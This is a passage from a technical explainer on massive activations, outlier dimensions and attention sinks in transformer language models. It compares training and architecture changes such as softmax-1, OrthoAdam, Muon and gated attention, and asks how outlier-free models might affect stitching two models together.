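weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

With softmax-1, a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. If a head gives each of 1,000 tokens a score of −10, ordinary softmax still distributes all of its attention among them, while softmax-1 distributes only about 4%. The head can therefore add almost nothing to the residual stream without using a sink token.

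The table gives results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. The largest values are averages over layers, and the attention column gives the share of cases in which the first token received the most attention.

| Training | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens | First token gets most attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 7,018 | 1,015 | 53% | 22.9 |
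| Adam, softmax-1 | 1,134 | 968 | 2% | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 4,285 | 433 | 42% | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 318 | 262 | 2% | 22.8 |

Softmax-1 mainly reduced the first token's values, and OrthoAdam mainly reduced those of the other tokens. This suggests that massive activations and outlier dimensions have partly different causes. Changing the optimizer isn't always enough even for outlier dimensions, since OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference in a Llama-style model of the same size. Using both changes lowered that model's first-token values from 4,623 to 161.

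The learned scales in normalization also matter. Kaul and colleagues did a shorter training run with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, which removes Adam's dependence on coordinates. Kurtosis was 3.0 when RMSNorm had a single scale and 381 when each coordinate had its own. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, where outliers formed under Adam even without separate scales. Either separate scales or Adam's dependence on coordinates therefore seems to be sufficient to cause outliers.

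### A trillion tokens without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters without outliers, using an optimizer called Muon. If the averaged gradient of a weight matrix is UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal, Muon takes a step along UVᵀ. Rotating the residual stream rotates this step in the same way, so Muon doesn't favour any coordinates.

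They also gave RMSNorm a single scale for all coordinates. They trained the embedding table with Adam because Muon needed a lot of computation there. To spread any outliers over many coordinates, they added one learned matrix after the embedding table and another before the output. Both matrices can be merged into the adjacent weights after training.

In test runs on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon alone. Adding one of the other two changes to Muon lowered it to 67 or 703, depending on the change, and adding both lowered it to 0.04. Perplexity was 11.2 with all three changes and 11.4 with Adam. *S2D* (2026), which studied image-and-text models such as CLIP, reports large outliers with both Muon and AdamW, so changing the optimizer alone is probably not enough to prevent them.

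Park and colleagues trained the full version on a trillion tokens, and kurtosis stayed near zero. Training took 2% longer than with Adam. In 4-bit arithmetic, the model averaged 35.7% on ten tests, compared with 26.5% for a counterpart trained with Adam. It still had attention sinks. In the Adam model's sink heads, a few coordinates of the queries and keys had very large values, whereas in the outlier-free model these values were spread over many coordinates.

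Low kurtosis is weaker evidence that a model will be easy to stitch than that it will work well in low-precision arithmetic. Anthropic showed that a rotation alone can reduce kurtosis to 3. But a rotation doesn't change the length of a spike token's vector, and an affine stitching map can undo the rotation. Training without outliers would make stitching easier only if it also shortened that vector.

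In Kaul and colleagues' largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together probably prevented the first token's vector from being unusually long. The largest values were 182 at the first token and 132 elsewhere, compared with 56,798 and 7,051 in the ordinary model. Kurtosis was about 3 at all positions, so the first token's vector can't have been much longer than the others. Park and colleagues' kurtosis figure of 0.04 would also rule out a few very long vectors if they pooled the entries of many tokens, but not if they calculated kurtosis separately for each token.

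### Changing normalization or attention

Changes to the architecture can shrink massive activations even with an ordinary optimizer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several in their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Change | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, but with attention's input normalization applied only to queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
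| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Separate gate for each head, set by the token's current vector | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One such gate shared by all heads | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Fixed learned gate for each head | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

Changing the normalization made massive activations much smaller but left most of the sinks in place. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the extra RMSNorm limits each entry of a block's output to 64 times its learned scale. One block can then write a value in the thousands only if that scale is large. This limit doesn't always prevent massive activations, since Gemma 2 normalizes its block outputs and still has them. The version that normalizes queries and keys borrows from the OLMo models, and its small peak activation fits with the absence of massive activations in OLMo 2 7B.

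Gates also suppress attention sinks, but only if each head has its own gate and the gate's value depends on the text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sharing gates between heads, or applying them to the value vectors, shrank massive activations without reducing attention to the first token. Several methods can therefore produce sinks without massive activations.

Some released models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, already have no massive activations. GPT-OSS has a learned sink that works much like the 1 in softmax-1, and Qwen3-Next has gated attention. Qiu and colleagues found that the largest value in Qwen3-Next's residual stream was only 38.5. Both models still have an outlier dimension, which in Qwen3-Next is coordinate 1572.

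Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with linear attention, which doesn't force attention weights to sum to one. It too had outlier dimensions but no massive activations, and its largest activation was 510, compared with 6,000 in their standard model. RWKV is closely related to linear attention, so this result supports the guess that RWKV lacks the spikes that Pythia depends on.

### Do outliers return when a model has somewhere else to put them?

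Image transformers also have sinks, and Su and colleagues report that these fall on background patches with little information. One remedy is to add register tokens, which are spare tokens that absorb the unusually long vectors. This moves the outliers to known positions instead of removing them. It could still help a stitch, because the map could treat those positions separately.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tried an analogous change within the stream itself. If outliers form because one stream has to serve as both workspace and final answer, a separate stream for the answer should stay free of them. Vemula's model has a scratch stream D, which blocks can write to and erase, and a protected stream C, which can only accumulate:

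C_new = C + c · P(D)

Here c is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from C alone.

Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and compared them at similar loss. The table gives results for the larger models. The first measure divides the average magnitude of the largest coordinate by that of the median coordinate. The second divides the magnitude of the most prominent coordinate at the first token by its average magnitude over all tokens.

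| Model and stream | Largest coordinate relative to median | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Two streams, protected | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams with a stronger penalty on writing to C, protected | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier appeared in the protected stream at both sizes, in the same coordinate as in the scratch stream. With the stronger penalty, this outlier was more concentrated at the first token and was the top coordinate in 96% of layers, up from 58%. Vemula concluded that outliers reappear wherever the model reads its answer from, which suggests they serve a function.

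This conclusion goes further than the evidence. P starts as the identity, so at first the protected stream collects copies of the scratch stream, outliers included. Training may never have pushed the model to remove them. A stronger penalty also means fewer writes, so C changes less between layers and its top coordinate is more likely to stay the same.

The comparison with the standard model is also hard to interpret. That model's outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. The model with normalized queries and keys reached a similar loss with no concentration at the first token, so such concentration was evidently unnecessary in these small models. Vemula also trained only one model per configuration. The test shows that a separate output stream doesn't prevent outliers by itself, but it doesn't overturn the evidence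 that other changes can.

### Has anyone stitched models without outliers?

A literature search found no study that stitches two outlier-free language models or compares their residual streams. The closest was *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which stitched models whose feed-forward blocks used different nonlinear functions, either the common GeLU or an alternative called SoLU. Feeding a GeLU model's activations into a SoLU model raised the loss less than the reverse. An architectural choice can therefore affect how well models join, but the experiment wasn't about outliers.

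Kaul and colleagues' four training methods would make a good test. Researchers could train two models with each method from different random starts, fit an affine map between the two, and measure how much joining them raises the loss. Softmax-1 should reduce this increase if massive activations are an obstacle, and OrthoAdam should reduce it if outlier dimensions are. Similar increases for all four methods would suggest that the difficulty has another cause. The four GPT-2 models differed by only 0.4 in perplexity, so differences in quality would hardly affect the comparison.

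But GPT-2 barely depends on its massive activations, so a Llama-style version would be more informative. Park and colleagues have released their outlier-free model, but a fair test would need a second one trained from a different random initialization. Researchers could also try connecting GPT-OSS to Qwen3-Next, though their different tokenizers would make a failure hard to interpret.

### What would probably improve

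Scores would be easier to interpret, because a map could no longer get a high R² just by reproducing PC1. When Li and Subramani recorded no large activations in a model's middle layers, hundreds of principal components were needed to account for 50–90% of the variance. CKA between outlier-free models would also reflect more of the content, unless some other direction dominated.

Fitting the map would also be easier, because no token would have extreme leverage and the map would never have to create a spike from ordinary features. Normalization would cause less trouble, because an error in one coordinate could no longer rescale all the others.

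Researchers can already get some of these benefits by leaving spike tokens out of the fit and the score. Outlier-free models would help most when the joined model runs, because the stitch then has to supply a vector for every token, including the first.

Without spikes, exchanging layers within a model might also do less damage in one place, because there would be no step-up layer whose removal deprives every later layer of the same large value. Removing the first layer would probably still be catastrophic, as it is in GPT-2.

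### What would stay difficult

Two models trained without outliers would still have different coordinate systems. If anything, their coordinates would be more arbitrary, because an optimizer such as Muon has no preferred axes. An affine map can correct for the difference, but matching individual coordinates between the models would probably fail.

Models trained without outliers could still learn different features, which was a likely cause of the loss when Chen and colleagues joined Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. Unfamiliar text and mismatched tokenizers would still cause the same problems.

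The stream's format would probably still drift with depth, as it does in Pythia-12B even when the outlier dimensions are excluded from the comparison. Ordinary tokens' vectors would probably also still grow longer from layer to layer.

Models trained without outliers can still have attention sinks, but these could be harder to transfer than the sinks of ordinary models. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, if the first token has a spike of 1,000, errors of about 1 in every other coordinate would turn its vector by only 4 degrees. If the same token had no spike and all its entries were about 1, errors of that size could turn it by 45 degrees. Later heads would then be less likely to attend to it as a sink. A stitch between outlier-free models might therefore have to map the first token more accurately than a stitch between ordinary models.
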